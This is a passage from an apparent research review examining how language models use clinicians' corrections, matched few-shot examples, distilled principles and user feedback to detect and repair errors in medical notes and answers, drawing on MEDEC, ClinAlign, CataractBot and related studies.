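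The model's history supports both. In *BioMistral*, Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) further trained a general model, Mistral 7B Instruct, on about three billion tokens, mostly from medical research papers, in stretches of 2,048 tokens. In EHRNoteQA, 433 of the 962 patients have records of more than 3,000 tokens. Long records were already a problem for general models of this size. Kweon and colleagues found that a Mistral 7B Instruct model answered 73% of questions correctly for patients with shorter records but 54% for those with longer ones.

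The medical training itself seems to have done some harm. Labrak and colleagues compared BioMistral with the model it came from, giving each three worked examples. BioMistral did better on most of the medical exams, but it scored 37.6% on PubMedQA, against the original's 72.2%. Most of the models they made by merging the two models' weights scored close to 70%. PubMedQA was the only one of the ten tests that included a passage to read, and the hospital questions also require reading a supplied text. A model with more medical training can evidently be worse at using the text in its prompt, including any expert feedback placed there.

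Tanveer's experiment also suggests that a reviewer can be too weak to be useful. Llama-3.1-8B solved almost none of the mathematics problems, and as a reviewer it accepted 98 of the 100 solutions. It answers about nine in ten of the hospital questions correctly, so it is much better suited to reviewing those answers. Small models may be able to review answers in subjects where they answer most questions correctly, even if they can't in others.

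Larger models should be better reviewers, but they would have less to correct on this test. Liao and colleagues timed the pipeline with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 but report accuracy only for the five small models. Qwen3 already scores 92.4% without help. Given the error rates in the students' check, GPT-4o would mark only about 95% of the answers correct even if all of them were, so a perfect correction procedure could raise Qwen3's score by only about three points.

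## MEDEC: examples for correcting errors planted in clinical notes

Med-HEAL's prompts included one past mistake, apparently without the record needed to understand it. MEDEC, a collection of clinical notes, allows a better test because each example can include the whole note, the faulty sentence and the corrected one. Nearly half of its notes contain no error, so researchers can also count how often a model changes something that was already correct. But people planted the errors, so the model is correcting someone else's text rather than its own answer.

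### How the errors got into the notes

In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,848 texts. About 54% contain a single error and the rest contain none. The errors are of five types: a wrong diagnosis, a wrong next step in managing the patient, a wrong treatment, a wrong drug, or the wrong organism named as the cause of an infection.

Most of the texts (3,360) come from medical exam questions. Annotators added the right answer to the case description to make a correct text, and a wrong option to make a flawed one. For a newborn with a broken collarbone, the right answer was to pin the baby's sleeve to the shirt while the bone heals, and one of the wrong options was surgery. The other 488 texts are real notes from University of Washington hospitals. Medical students planted errors in half of them, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. A careful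 reader can therefore check the error against the rest of the note, which isn't possible with the advice to give a constipated baby water.

In MEDEC, a model has to detect whether a clinical note contains an error, find the sentence with the error and rewrite it. The test set has 925 texts, 475 with an error and 450 without. A worked example consists of a note with numbered sentences and the expected output. In one, a patient has stiff, painful hands after a cold, the last sentence is "Methotrexate is given", and the correction changes the drug to prednisone without explaining why. MEDEC's examples therefore contain experts' corrections but not their criticisms.

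### The 2024 shared task

Seventeen teams competed on MEDEC in 2024, and many put worked examples in their prompts. A team from the University of Edinburgh gave GPT-4 eight examples with brief reasoning, plus hints from a smaller model trained to locate the error. The winning team, WangLab, searched collections of medical exam questions for cases similar to the exam-based texts. For the hospital notes, it used separate steps to detect, locate and correct the error, and had a program choose the prompts and examples.

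Searching exam questions is a sensible way to win the competition, but a search can find the answer to the exact case in the note, so a win is little evidence that a model can learn from corrections. The effect of examples is also hard to isolate in the competition's results because the teams changed many things at once.

### No examples, random examples and matched examples

Ahmed and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on nine models. They gave each model no examples, random examples, or matched examples, which a program chose because their text resembled the note being checked. All the examples came from MEDEC's training set. Ten examples worked best in preliminary tests, but the researchers also tried using just one.

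They report false-alarm rates only for GPT-4.1. The table below includes the share of errors noticed, which follows from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates. In the fourth column, a text counts as right if the model picked the faulty sentence or correctly found no error. The correction score is the average of the three text-similarity measures described earlier.

| Examples in the prompt | Errors noticed | False alarms on error-free texts | Right sentence or no error | Correction score |
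|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 27.7% | 65.7% | 0.641 |
| One random | 67% | 26.9% | 66.7% | 0.601 |
| Ten random | 67% | 24.4% | 67.0% | 0.631 |
| One matched | 69% | 25.2% | 68.1% | 0.627 |
| Ten matched | 67% | 21.1% | 70.4% | 0.671 |

With ten matched examples instead of ten random ones, GPT-4.1 detected the same share of errors but raised about 15 fewer false alarms on the 450 error-free texts. This drop in false alarms accounts for its entire improvement in distinguishing notes with errors from those without. It also located slightly more errors, about 296 of 475 compared with 288 with random examples.

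The study's abstract reports that random examples increased false alarms, but for GPT-4.1 they reduced false alarms. The abstract also reports that matching raised recall (the share of errors found) by 5–10% when locating the faulty sentence, but the detailed results show a rise of under two percentage points for GPT-4.1 and about one for GPT-5.

Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 detected nearly all the errors, about 96% with random examples and 95% with matched ones. Its overall accuracy was only a little higher than GPT-4.1's, so it must also have flagged about 55% of the error-free texts with random examples and 48% with matched ones. As with GPT-4.1, matching reduced false alarms without increasing the share of errors detected.

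The pattern is fairly consistent across all nine models. This table gives the percentage of texts that each model correctly classified as containing an error or not, followed by its correction score.

| Model | No examples | Ten random | Ten matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.9 / 0.529 | 61.0 / 0.530 | 61.8 / 0.535 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.3 / 0.512 | 63.3 / 0.539 | 65.1 / 0.566 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 / 0.558 | 64.7 / 0.586 | 68.1 / 0.671 |
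| GPT-4.1 | 68.1 / 0.641 | 71.2 / 0.631 | 72.9 / 0.671 |
| GPT-5 | 67.6 / 0.621 | 71.1 / 0.647 | 74.1 / 0.645 |
| o1-mini | 69.1 / 0.619 | 70.0 / 0.659 | 72.3 / 0.688 |
| o4-mini | 67.6 / 0.562 | 69.0 / 0.557 | 70.8 / 0.591 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 / 0.280 | 69.3 / 0.290 | 71.2 / 0.354 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1 / 0.392 | 59.9 / 0.405 | 60.1 / 0.412 |

Matched examples beat random ones on detection for every model, by 1.9 points on average. The correction score rose for every model except GPT-5. Claude's correction scores are probably low because it tends to add a paragraph of explanation to the corrected sentence, which lowers text-similarity scores.

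The comparison with prompts that had no examples is less reliable. For five of the nine models, the no-example results match the figures in the original MEDEC paper almost exactly, so they seem to come from that paper. Its prompt lacked the general tips that Ahmed and colleagues added to theirs, and those tips may explain some of the difference.

### Why matching might reduce needless corrections

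Asking a model to look for errors encourages it to find some, even in correct notes. Examples of correct notes counteract this. About 44% of the training texts are error-free, so ten random examples would include four or five of them on average. That could explain why GPT-4.1 raised fewer false alarms with ten random examples than with one.

Matching should help further because the error-free examples then resemble the note being checked. Ahmed and colleagues report that with random examples, models often altered routine statements such as "The patient was started on lisinopril" (a blood-pressure drug). If the prompt includes a sentence about a similar patient starting a similar drug, and the experts left it unchanged, the model should be less likely to alter the statement in the new note. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by removing the error-free examples.

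Examples seemed to have the opposite effect on GPT-5 Mini in the MedExpert experiments, but the instructions also changed in those experiments and stayed the same in the MEDEC ones.

Ahmed and colleagues also say that matching helps models read clinical shorthand. A note might contain "Pt c/o SOB" (the patient complains of shortness of breath), and an example that uses "SOB" in the same way could prevent a misreading. The evidence for this benefit is weak because all the training texts come from exam questions, which use far less shorthand than hospital notes, and the study reports no separate score for abbreviations.

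Many exam questions in this dataset supplied both a correct and a flawed text. If one was in the training set and the other in the test set, matching would tend to retrieve the training text and reveal the answer. The gains are small enough that this probably didn't happen often, but anyone repeating the experiment should rule it out.

### What the false alarms would mean in practice

The damage rate can't be higher than the false-alarm rate, and may be lower, since a needless edit may only reword a sentence or add something harmless. The repair rate can't be much higher than the share of errors located. For GPT-4.1 with ten matched examples, the damage rate is therefore at most 21% and the repair rate at most roughly 62%.

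Half of MEDEC's test notes contain an error, so these numbers look better than they would in most clinics. If only 50 notes in 1,000 contained an error and the rates stayed the same, GPT-4.1 would locate about 31 of the errors and propose needless changes to about 200 of the 950 error-free notes. GPT-5 would locate about 43 errors and propose changes to about 450 error-free notes. Either model could still help a clinician by flagging notes to reread, but neither should rewrite notes unsupervised.

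In two further runs, help with finding the error made a large difference to GPT-4.1's results, as it had in the older experiments with logic puzzles. When every text contained an error, so that the model didn't have to decide whether there was one, it found the faulty sentence in 79% of them, compared with 62% in the ordinary test. When it was also told which sentence was wrong, its correction score rose from 0.671 to 0.722.

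### Where models and doctors differed

The two doctors did the same tasks on 569 of the test texts. Ben Abacha and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview caught more errors of every type than either doctor, but was less accurate overall because it also reported errors that weren't there. It flagged about 62% of the error-free texts, a figure calculated from its published scores.

Ahmed and colleagues found that doctors handled errors better than models when the errors depended on several parts of a note, such as a treatment plan that conflicts with earlier measurements of the patient's circulation. Management errors were the hardest for GPT-4.1, which noticed 61% of them with matched examples, compared with 83% and 69% for the doctors. Models did well when the fix was to swap one diagnosis or drug for another.

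The study also reports that models often pick a sentence next to the faulty one and that doctors rarely do, but the doctors' scores don't support the second claim. On the hospital notes, the first doctor correctly judged whether there was an error 76% of the time, but identified the right sentence only 42% of the time.

Some of the disagreement comes from doubtful reference corrections. In one text, a woman with anaemia and heartburn has a test for blood in her stool, and the reference replaces this with a referral for endoscopy, an examination of the gut with a camera. It isn't obvious that the stool test was an error. One doctor judged the text correct, and the other wanted follow-up of an earlier cervical biopsy. GPT-4.1 and o1-mini both changed a sentence about vitamin B12.

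Iwase, Okuyama and Iwasawa (2025), in *MEDRECT*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro screen the 597 exam-based test texts for faults of this kind. They dropped 139 of them (23%), mostly because the supposed error was ambiguous. One text labelled correct gives a patient's height as 5 feet 40 inches, and MEDEC would count flagging this as a false alarm. *MExAS* (2026), a test of how well models search large collections of documents, left out 48 of 531 MEDEC texts because they refer to a missing figure. MEDRECT's 23% is only a rough estimate because a model did the screening, but some of the false alarms in these studies are surely fair objections.

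### Newer models and better instructions

Being newer was not enough for models to overtake the doctors. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tested four leading models from 2025 with the original MEDEC prompt, without examples, and then used a program to improve the instructions for GPT-5. The table shows how often each correctly identified whether a text contained an error. Always answering "error" would score 51% on the full test set.

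| | Exam-based texts | Hospital notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Second doctor | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| Grok 4 | 69.4% | 63.7% | 67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 52.4% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5, improved instructions | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |

The method for improving the instructions also learns from corrections. GPT-5 judged batches of training texts. A second copy of the model then read the verdicts, together with each planted error and its correction, and rewrote the instructions to prevent similar mistakes. The program tried the new versions on separate texts and kept the ones that did well.

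The best instructions contain a few medical facts, such as the usual cause of infection in a heart valve on the right side. Most of the text, however, tells the model to be conservative, to change only what is clearly wrong, and not to replace one acceptable option with another. Myles and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms, although the model also missed slightly more errors.

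The gain was larger on the hospital notes (15 points) than on the exam-based texts (about 10), even though the program wrote the instructions using only exam-based texts. Specific medical facts probably wouldn't transfer that well, but a rule about when to leave a sentence unchanged could. GPT-5 also scored higher with these instructions (78.5%) than with ten matched examples in the study by Ahmed and colleagues (74.1%). The two studies used different starting prompts, so the comparison isn't clean. The program also drew on over 2,000 training texts. Myles and colleagues scored only detection, so it's unclear whether the corrections improved as well.

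### Other languages

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built *MedErrBench*, a similar test in English, Chinese and Arabic that covers ten types of error. Two clinicians reviewed every text. The researchers compared prompts with and without examples for two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5, apparently on the 200 Chinese test texts. In all six comparisons, the model judged between 5 and 17 more texts correctly when it had examples. Any one of these differences could be due to chance, but it is encouraging that they are all in the same direction.

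The best difficulty level for the examples varied by model. Doubao did best with medium-difficulty examples and Gemini 2.0 Flash with hard ones, while DeepSeek wrote its best corrections after easy ones. Someone choosing examples for a new model would have to try several sets.

Models' scores also varied by language. Doubao located the error, or correctly found none, in 77% of English texts, 74% of Chinese texts and 51% of Arabic texts. The three sets aren't translations of each other, and the Arabic one focuses more on factual recall, so language alone doesn't explain the gap. Clinicians also found problems in about 12% of the Arabic data, including outdated procedures and inappropriate corrections.

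### Reasoning at length

The MEDRECT study covers Japanese and English, using the screened MEDEC texts for English. Its most useful comparison is of Qwen3-32B with and without lengthy reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised the share of errors the model located from 48.0% to 72.5% in Japanese and from 73.3% to 83.5% in English.

Reasoning helped much less with detecting whether a text contained an error. With it, Qwen3's F1 score rose from 0.637 to 0.723 in Japanese and from 0.704 to 0.740 in English. A program that called every text flawed would score 0.713 in Japanese and 0.693 in English. When Iwase and colleagues trained Qwen3 on about 8,000 worked cases, it again located more errors but did not clearly improve at detecting whether a text contained one.

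One of their examples shows a needless correction. An error-free note describes a woman with weak shoulders and a facial rash. Her routine blood tests are normal, and her doctors diagnose dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of muscle and skin. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both changed the note to say that tests showed raised muscle enzymes. That result would be typical of the disease, but it isn't in the original note.

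The paper also compares its models with MEDEC's doctors, but their scores for finding the sentence with the error are not directly comparable. The models' scores cover only texts that contain an error, while the doctors' scores also include error-free texts. GPT-5 scored 90.7% on this task, and the doctors scored 76.7% and 64.6%. Detection was measured the same way for both, and GPT-5 scored 71.7% on the exam-based texts, between the two doctors' scores.

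### Several models checking each other

In *MedGuards*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make error detection more reliable by having two copies of a model check each note separately. If they disagree, a third copy decides after reading their reasoning and stated confidence. The same arrangement then locates the sentence containing the error, and a single copy rewrites it.

On MEDEC, this raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's detection accuracy from 58.9% to 71.3%. Most of the gain seems to come from dividing up the work, since accuracy was already 68.8% with one copy detecting and locating the error and another correcting it. The third copy was poor at settling disagreements. It reached the right verdict in 50 of 107 disputed cases with Doubao as the underlying model, and in 97 of 200 with GPT-4o-mini, which is no better than chance. When the two Doubao checkers agreed, they were right 80% of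 the time. It may therefore be more useful to refer disagreements to a clinician than to have another model settle them.

Adding a second corrector, which wrote a final version from the first corrector's version, lowered the average similarity score from about 0.55 to 0.37. Some of that drop may come from sound rewording, but it's a reason to be cautious about repeated polishing. Two doctors rated 20 corrections from each setup, and the full system raised the average rating from 0.43 to 0.48 out of 1 for Gemini and from 0.38 to 0.48 for GPT-4o-mini. The doctors gave the same rating only 57.5% of the time, so these differences are too small to rely on.

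MedGuards also reports that Gemini identified the faulty sentence 61% of the time when it could write the sentence out, but only 36% of the time when it had to give the sentence's number. Studies that ask for a number may therefore count some numbering mistakes as failures to spot the medical error.

### From planted errors to a model's own

The lesson about restraint should carry over best to models reviewing their own answers, because they also have to leave sound answers alone. The use of matched or error-free examples doesn't depend on who wrote the text. A set of clinicians' criticisms should therefore include answers that clinicians read and approved.

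The rates of finding and fixing errors are less likely to carry over to models correcting their own answers. GPT-4o answers about 88% of MedQA's exam questions correctly when it sees the options, but it judged only 66% of MEDEC's texts correctly, even though most of them come from the same collection. The options make the exam easier, but models evidently often fail to use what they know when reading someone else's note. When a model has written the wrong diagnosis itself, it is more likely to lack the necessary knowledge, and examples seldom supply it.

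A model may also be less willing to question an error in its own reply than the same error in a user's message, as Tsui found. MEDEC presents every note as someone else's work, so it tests models under the easier condition. However, Ben Abacha and colleagues suggest that correcting a text no model wrote may be harder than drafting a new answer, though they didn't test this.

Presenting a model's answer as a colleague's draft is easy to try and might help with slips. It would help less with mistakes that come from false information the model has learned. When Tsui presented models' real errors this way, the models still missed most of them.

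Researchers could use MEDEC's method to test whether a model can correct its own mistakes. They could take exam questions that the model gets wrong when it isn't shown the answer options, write its wrong answers into the case descriptions, and mix these texts with others that contain errors planted by people or no errors. Half the prompts would present the text as the model's own earlier work and half as a colleague's. Both versions would be tested with no examples, random examples and matched examples. Comparing how well the model corrects the two kinds of error would show how far MEDEC's results apply to a model's own mistakes.

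## Clinicians' judgements reused: ClinAlign's principles and a hospital chatbot

On MEDEC, GPT-5 seemed to do better with general instructions distilled from many corrections than with ten matched examples. ClinAlign applies a similar idea to whole answers. It condenses physicians' judgements into general principles, which a model then uses to revise its own draft. An eye hospital in India instead added its doctors' corrections to the reference material that a chatbot uses to answer patients.

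### How physicians' judgements became 119 principles

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, started from questions that people had put to chatbots, each with two answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to pick out the 7,034 medical questions. Three physicians chose the better answer in each pair, and the majority decided. All three agreed on only 55.2% of the pairs.

GPT-5.1 then read each question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. One physician pointed out wrong, vague or missing criteria, and a second checked the revised version. Three quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round and the rest by the third. The researchers call the finished set HealthRubrics.

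The 111 physicians spent 632 hours on this, or roughly five and a half minutes per question, at a cost of about $15,000. Each physician's step took about a minute if those hours include the votes as well as the reviews, or about two minutes if they cover only the reviews. K-QA's physicians spent over two hours per answer. A minute or two is enough to notice an unsafe recommendation, but probably not to check a dose against a guideline.

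To make the judgements reusable, the researchers and physicians defined 29 categories of question. Three cover how urgent the question is, three cover how much is uncertain, two cover whether the user is a health professional, and 21 cover the task, from emergency triage to insurance paperwork. GPT-5.1 assigned each rubric to the categories it fitted. Within each category, a program grouped criteria with similar meanings, and GPT-5.1 replaced each group of about 60 with a single sentence. It repeated this until fewer than 100 sentences remained, then reduced those to five candidate principles per category. Physicians edited the candidates until they agreed on a final set of 119, called HealthPrinciples.

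One principle applies when only an examination or a test could settle the question. The answer should then state its limits, avoid a definite diagnosis or dose, and suggest a low-risk next step. All four principles that the paper prints as examples concern this kind of conduct, and none contains a medical fact. Replacing 60 criteria with one sentence loses the details that appear in only one of them. For example, the rule that infants under six months should have no water would appear in very few rubrics, so it would probably disappear.

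### Revising an answer with the principles

A model can use the principles without retraining:

1. The model classifies the question by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and task.
2. A program looks up the principles for those categories. (For the training questions, it found about 23 on average.)
3. The model turns the principles into a checklist for this question, aimed at likely faults in its draft.
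4. It revises the draft using the checklist, and can then repeat the process.

In the case of the constipated child, the missing age is what ClinAlign calls reducible uncertainty, because the parent could supply it in a reply. A principle for such cases would presumably require the model to ask for it, and asking might be enough to prevent the harm. The instructions forbid medical requirements that go beyond the principles and the user's messages, so the checklist wouldn't mention water, and the model would already have to know the age limit.

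This is similar in form to the situation this report examines, because the model corrects its own answer using experts' judgements of other answers. But the model is given general rules, not examples of flawed answers and their corrections. The published prompts also include no step for deciding whether a draft needs revising, so the damage rate matters a good deal.

### Gains from revision and gains from training

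Lyu and colleagues tested self-revision on HealthBench-Hard, a harder subset of HealthBench. Scores rose consistently across models and levelled off after a few rounds. The paper shows these results only in a graph, without printed scores for each model or round. It also doesn't report how much longer the answers became or how many good answers got worse.

Both omissions make the gain hard to interpret. A checklist encourages a model to add things, which can raise the score just by making the answer longer. Rubrics miss most wrong doses, so a higher score doesn't rule out new mistakes. There is also no comparison with revising the same drafts without the principles.

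The paper's best-known result, 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, comes from training a model to write answers that another model scores highly against rubrics. The table gives scores in percent. LLMEval-Med is a Chinese medical test.

| Model | Rubrics used in training | HealthBench-Hard | All of HealthBench | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 5.2 | 40.6 | 66.1 |
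| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2 | 46.9 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Physicians' revisions | 22.9 | 51.0 | 81.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Written from the principles | 24.4 | 51.1 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | From the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2 | 52.9 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 15.0 | 46.8 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | From the principles, with 16,872 more questions | 33.4 | 59.5 | 79.8 |

Most of the small model's gain on the hard questions came from GPT-5.1's draft rubrics. The physicians' revisions added 1.7 points on those questions and 4.1 on HealthBench as a whole, while the safety score fell by 3.6. These gains understate the physicians' contribution, because the drafts already reflected their choice between the two answers. That choice may have accounted for most of the benefit, and it takes much less time than revising a rubric.

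The principles did about as well as the individually revised rubrics on the same 7,034 questions, so condensing the rubrics lost little that HealthBench measures. The larger model scored 33.4%, ahead of OpenAI's o3 (31.6%) but behind Baichuan-M2 (34.7%), a medical model of similar size.

### How far the gain is built into the test

Several of HealthBench's seven conversation themes closely resemble ClinAlign's categories. Emergency referrals correspond to urgency, responding under uncertainty and seeking context both correspond to uncertainty, and adapting to the user's expertise has a direct counterpart. ClinAlign's questions came from elsewhere, so the researchers didn't simply copy the test. But a checklist based on these categories covers much of what HealthBench's rubrics reward, so part of the gain probably comes from this overlap.

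*Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much this matters, using a more explicit version of the same idea. The researchers condensed HealthBench's rubrics into 29 general criteria and placed them in the prompt before the model's first answer. One criterion is not to invent clinical information that the user hasn't reported. The researchers compared giving all 29 with giving only those that a model had rated relevant to the question, about 11 or 12 on average. They also used CSEDB, a Chinese test whose rubrics follow a different scheme.

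| Model | HealthBench data tasks, all criteria | HealthBench data tasks, relevant criteria | CSEDB, all criteria | CSEDB, relevant criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32.8 | 44.5 | 24.4 | 38.8 |
| o3 | 39.1 | 50.9 | 44.5 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5 | 48.6 | 59.7 | 49.1 | 56.8 |

Leaving out the irrelevant criteria raised scores by 8 to 17 points, which is a reason to match principles to the question, as ClinAlign does. Yang and colleagues also found that the relevant criteria improved these three models on both tests, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on HealthBench's scoring.

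Their models were given the criteria before writing anything. To meet Huang and colleagues' standard for self-correction, ClinAlign would also have to be tested with its checklist provided before the first draft.

It is also unclear how much physicians' input improves the principles. In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) had a model write a rubric for each question from medical sources it found online, with no clinician involved. These rubrics covered 50.2% of the requirements that physicians had written for HealthBench questions, compared with about 41% for rubrics that GPT-4o wrote from the question alone. Revising answers with the automatic rubrics improved their quality by 9.2%. To justify the physicians' time, ClinAlign's principles would have to work better than automatic rubrics like these.

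### A chatbot that stores its doctors' corrections

CataractBot answers questions over WhatsApp from cataract patients and their companions at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) covers 24 weeks in which 318 people used it.

The chatbot answers only from a knowledge base that the hospital compiled, and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. The patient gets the answer at once, marked as unverified. A doctor then judges whether the answer is accurate and complete, or a coordinator does if the question is practical, such as one about appointment times. If it isn't, the reviewer writes a correction, and the chatbot sends the patient a new version.

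Corrections enter the knowledge base only after a senior surgeon approves them. The surgeon reviewed 290 questions with their checked answers and approved 205, editing about half of those first. Most edits added information, and some replaced dates or staff names with wording that would suit any patient. The stored answers were on average 84% longer than the first expert's versions. When another patient asks something similar, the chatbot can use the stored answer. Because it receives the right information without the earlier mistake or the criticism, this method prevents errors in first answers but doesn't test whether a model can repair a flawed one.

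The staff received 1,797 answers to check. They accepted 1,347, rejected 319 and gave no verdict on the rest. Nearly half of the rejected answers were some form of "I don't know". The stored corrections dealt mainly with omissions. About 76% added information, and only 7.8% of corrections to medical answers fixed a factual error.

### Did the corrections cause the improvement?

Staff judged 65.6% of answers accurate and complete in the first four weeks and 84.6% in the last four. Sachdeva and colleagues attribute the increase to the growing knowledge base, but they had no control group, so other changes over the 24 weeks could have contributed.

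A shift from practical to medical questions can't explain the whole rise in acceptance. Staff accepted 84.5% of medical answers and 69.5% of practical ones over the full period. If those rates had stayed constant, even switching from only practical to only medical questions would have raised acceptance by 15 percentage points, less than the 19 observed.

Questions could also have become easier within each type. About 37% of all messages were taps on questions the chatbot suggested, and the study doesn't report whether this share grew. The doctors may have become more lenient, or more used to the chatbot's phrasing. Staff also left about a quarter of the practical questions unchecked, often because the answer depended on the individual patient and couldn't be stored. If they skipped more of these over time, the acceptance rate would have risen even if the answers hadn't improved.

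The fall in "I don't know" replies, by about eight percentage points, is more direct evidence that the corrections helped, but it too has other possible explanations. Gaps in the knowledge base caused only 37.5% of these replies. Another 29.4% came from questions that no general entry could answer because they were about a particular patient, such as the right blood sugar level before that person's surgery.

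The corrections probably produced a good part of the rise, since patients kept asking about the same few subjects, such as what they could do after surgery. The hospital could measure the effect by asking the chatbot the last month's questions twice, once with the original knowledge base and once with the final one. Doctors would then grade both sets of answers without knowing which was which.

Stored corrections also made the chatbot's answers inconsistent. The chatbot told a patient that they could wash their hair ten days after surgery, and a doctor approved the answer. Another doctor changed this to two weeks, and the surgeon added that version to the knowledge base too. The chatbot then answered "10 days", "2 weeks" or "10-14 days" at different times, and doctors kept correcting it to suit their own preferences. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest giving each doctor a separate section of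 the knowledge base. This would stop the contradictions, but patients would still get different advice depending on their surgeon.

### Principles, stored corrections and examples

| | Principles | Stored corrections | Few-shot examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they convey best | General habits, such as asking for missing details | Specific facts and local practice | Typical errors, and what a good correction looks like |
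| Expert time | 632 hours for the rubrics behind the 119 principles | About 8 hours to write 301 corrections, plus the time to check every answer | About 22 hours for ten, at K-QA's rate |
| What makes them outdated | Changes in what clinicians expect, or in models' habits | New guidelines or hospital rules | New guidelines, or models that no longer make those errors |

The eight hours is an estimate, based on the average of 1.6 minutes between rejecting an answer and sending the correction. Checking the answers must have taken much longer, but the hospital needed that work anyway to protect its patients. Examples could take far less than 22 hours to produce if clinicians worked at ClinAlign's speed. Working that fast would be risky for a prompt with only ten examples, because many of MedExpert's marks failed a second check.

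The three methods would help with different parts of the answer about the constipated child. A principle could prompt the model to ask the child's age, and a stored correction could supply the rule about water. An example could show the model how to add the warning without changing the sound advice for older children. On MEDEC, examples were most useful for this kind of restraint, and ClinAlign's published procedure has no clear substitute for them.

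Another ClinAlign experiment suggests that stating what a good answer needs may carry over to new questions better than showing good answers. Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy HealthBench's rubrics. The model's score rose from 41.3% to about 52% on the 3,000 questions those answers addressed, but showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 others. Training that scored answers against rubrics did improve answers to new questions. Both results come from training rather than prompting, so they are only weak evidence that few-shot examples should come with a statement of the general rule they illustrate.

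Stored corrections go out of date fastest because they contain the most specific facts, but they are also the easiest to update. If the hospital changes its advice on washing hair, someone can find the relevant entries and replace them. A few-shot example is just as easy to replace, provided that someone writes a new one. A principle should last longer because it contains little detail about particular treatments. If a principle is wrong, however, the fault will be harder to trace, since each one may combine criteria from hundreds of rubrics.

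## Feedback on the answer at hand, from right and wrong experts

A physician who has read the constipation answer and objects to its advice about water has already found the error for the model. Models should therefore repair more answers with this kind of feedback than with criticism of other answers, so the number they repair with it is a rough upper limit on the repairs that few-shot examples could bring. Few-shot examples could still be better at preventing damage to sound advice, because they can show a model which advice to leave alone, something a comment about one error doesn't do.

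### The fix, the problem, or only "wrong"

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much different comments help. Their data are general, not medical. They took 500 hard questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then made four flawed versions of each answer, each with one planted error:

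- **Reversed cause and effect.** Inflation forced the central bank to raise interest rates, and the flawed version has the rate rise causing the inflation.
- **Crucial omission.** A command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes everyone.
- **Swapped name.** The answer recommends the wrong programming library.
- **Reversed logic.** An installation that only administrators should run becomes one that only other users should run.

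Gemini also wrote three short comments on each error, in the style of a hurried user. One gave the fix, one pointed to the problem, and one said only that the answer was wrong. For the constipated child, the comments might be "no water for babies under six months", "the water advice isn't right" and "wrong".

Gemini 3 Flash itself and Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, each revised the flawed answers with and without a comment. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, then used the comment containing the fix to judge whether each revision had made that fix. The table gives the percentage of errors repaired.

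| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| Only "wrong" | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| The problem | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| The fix | 95.6 | 80.8 |

(The text of the paper gives Qwen's repairs as 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with the fix. The table's figures match the paper's breakdown by type of error, so they are probably the right ones. The gain exceeds 30 points either way.)

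Gemini repaired most of the errors without any comment. The rest of the answer was strong and often contradicted the planted error, and Gemini could presumably solve many of the problems itself. A comment containing the fix therefore added only nine points for Gemini, compared with about 30 for Qwen. If few-shot examples can't do better than such a comment, those are the most they could add on errors like these. Weaker models don't always gain as much as Qwen did. In a first test on about 400 answers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b repaired 48.5% without feedback and 54.7% with it.

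For both models, about a third of the full gain came from learning only that the answer was wrong. Criticism of other answers can't supply this information. A closely matched example might hint at the problem, so the third row of the table is probably a more realistic upper limit on the gain from examples than the last row. The comparison between rows is rough because the researchers tested the two vaguer comments on only 400 cases each.

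A vague comment may also mislead. In a separate breakdown for Gemini, the repair rate for reversed causes fell from 84.8% to 79.6% when the only feedback was "wrong". The difference is about five answers and could be chance, but a model told only that something is wrong may well change a part of the answer that was correct.

Unlike in MedExpert, omissions were no harder to repair than the other errors. With the fix, Qwen repaired 79.1% of them, compared with 78.9% to 83.1% for the other types. The planted omissions left out details that the answer needed to work, such as a condition in a command. These are easier to notice than a missing warning that one physician would want and another might not.

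Every answer in the experiment contained an error, so the experiment couldn't measure how often revision makes a correct answer wrong. The automatic judge checked whether revisions had introduced new errors, but the answers were long and technical, and the people who checked a sample said they couldn't rule such errors out.

### Feedback from real conversations

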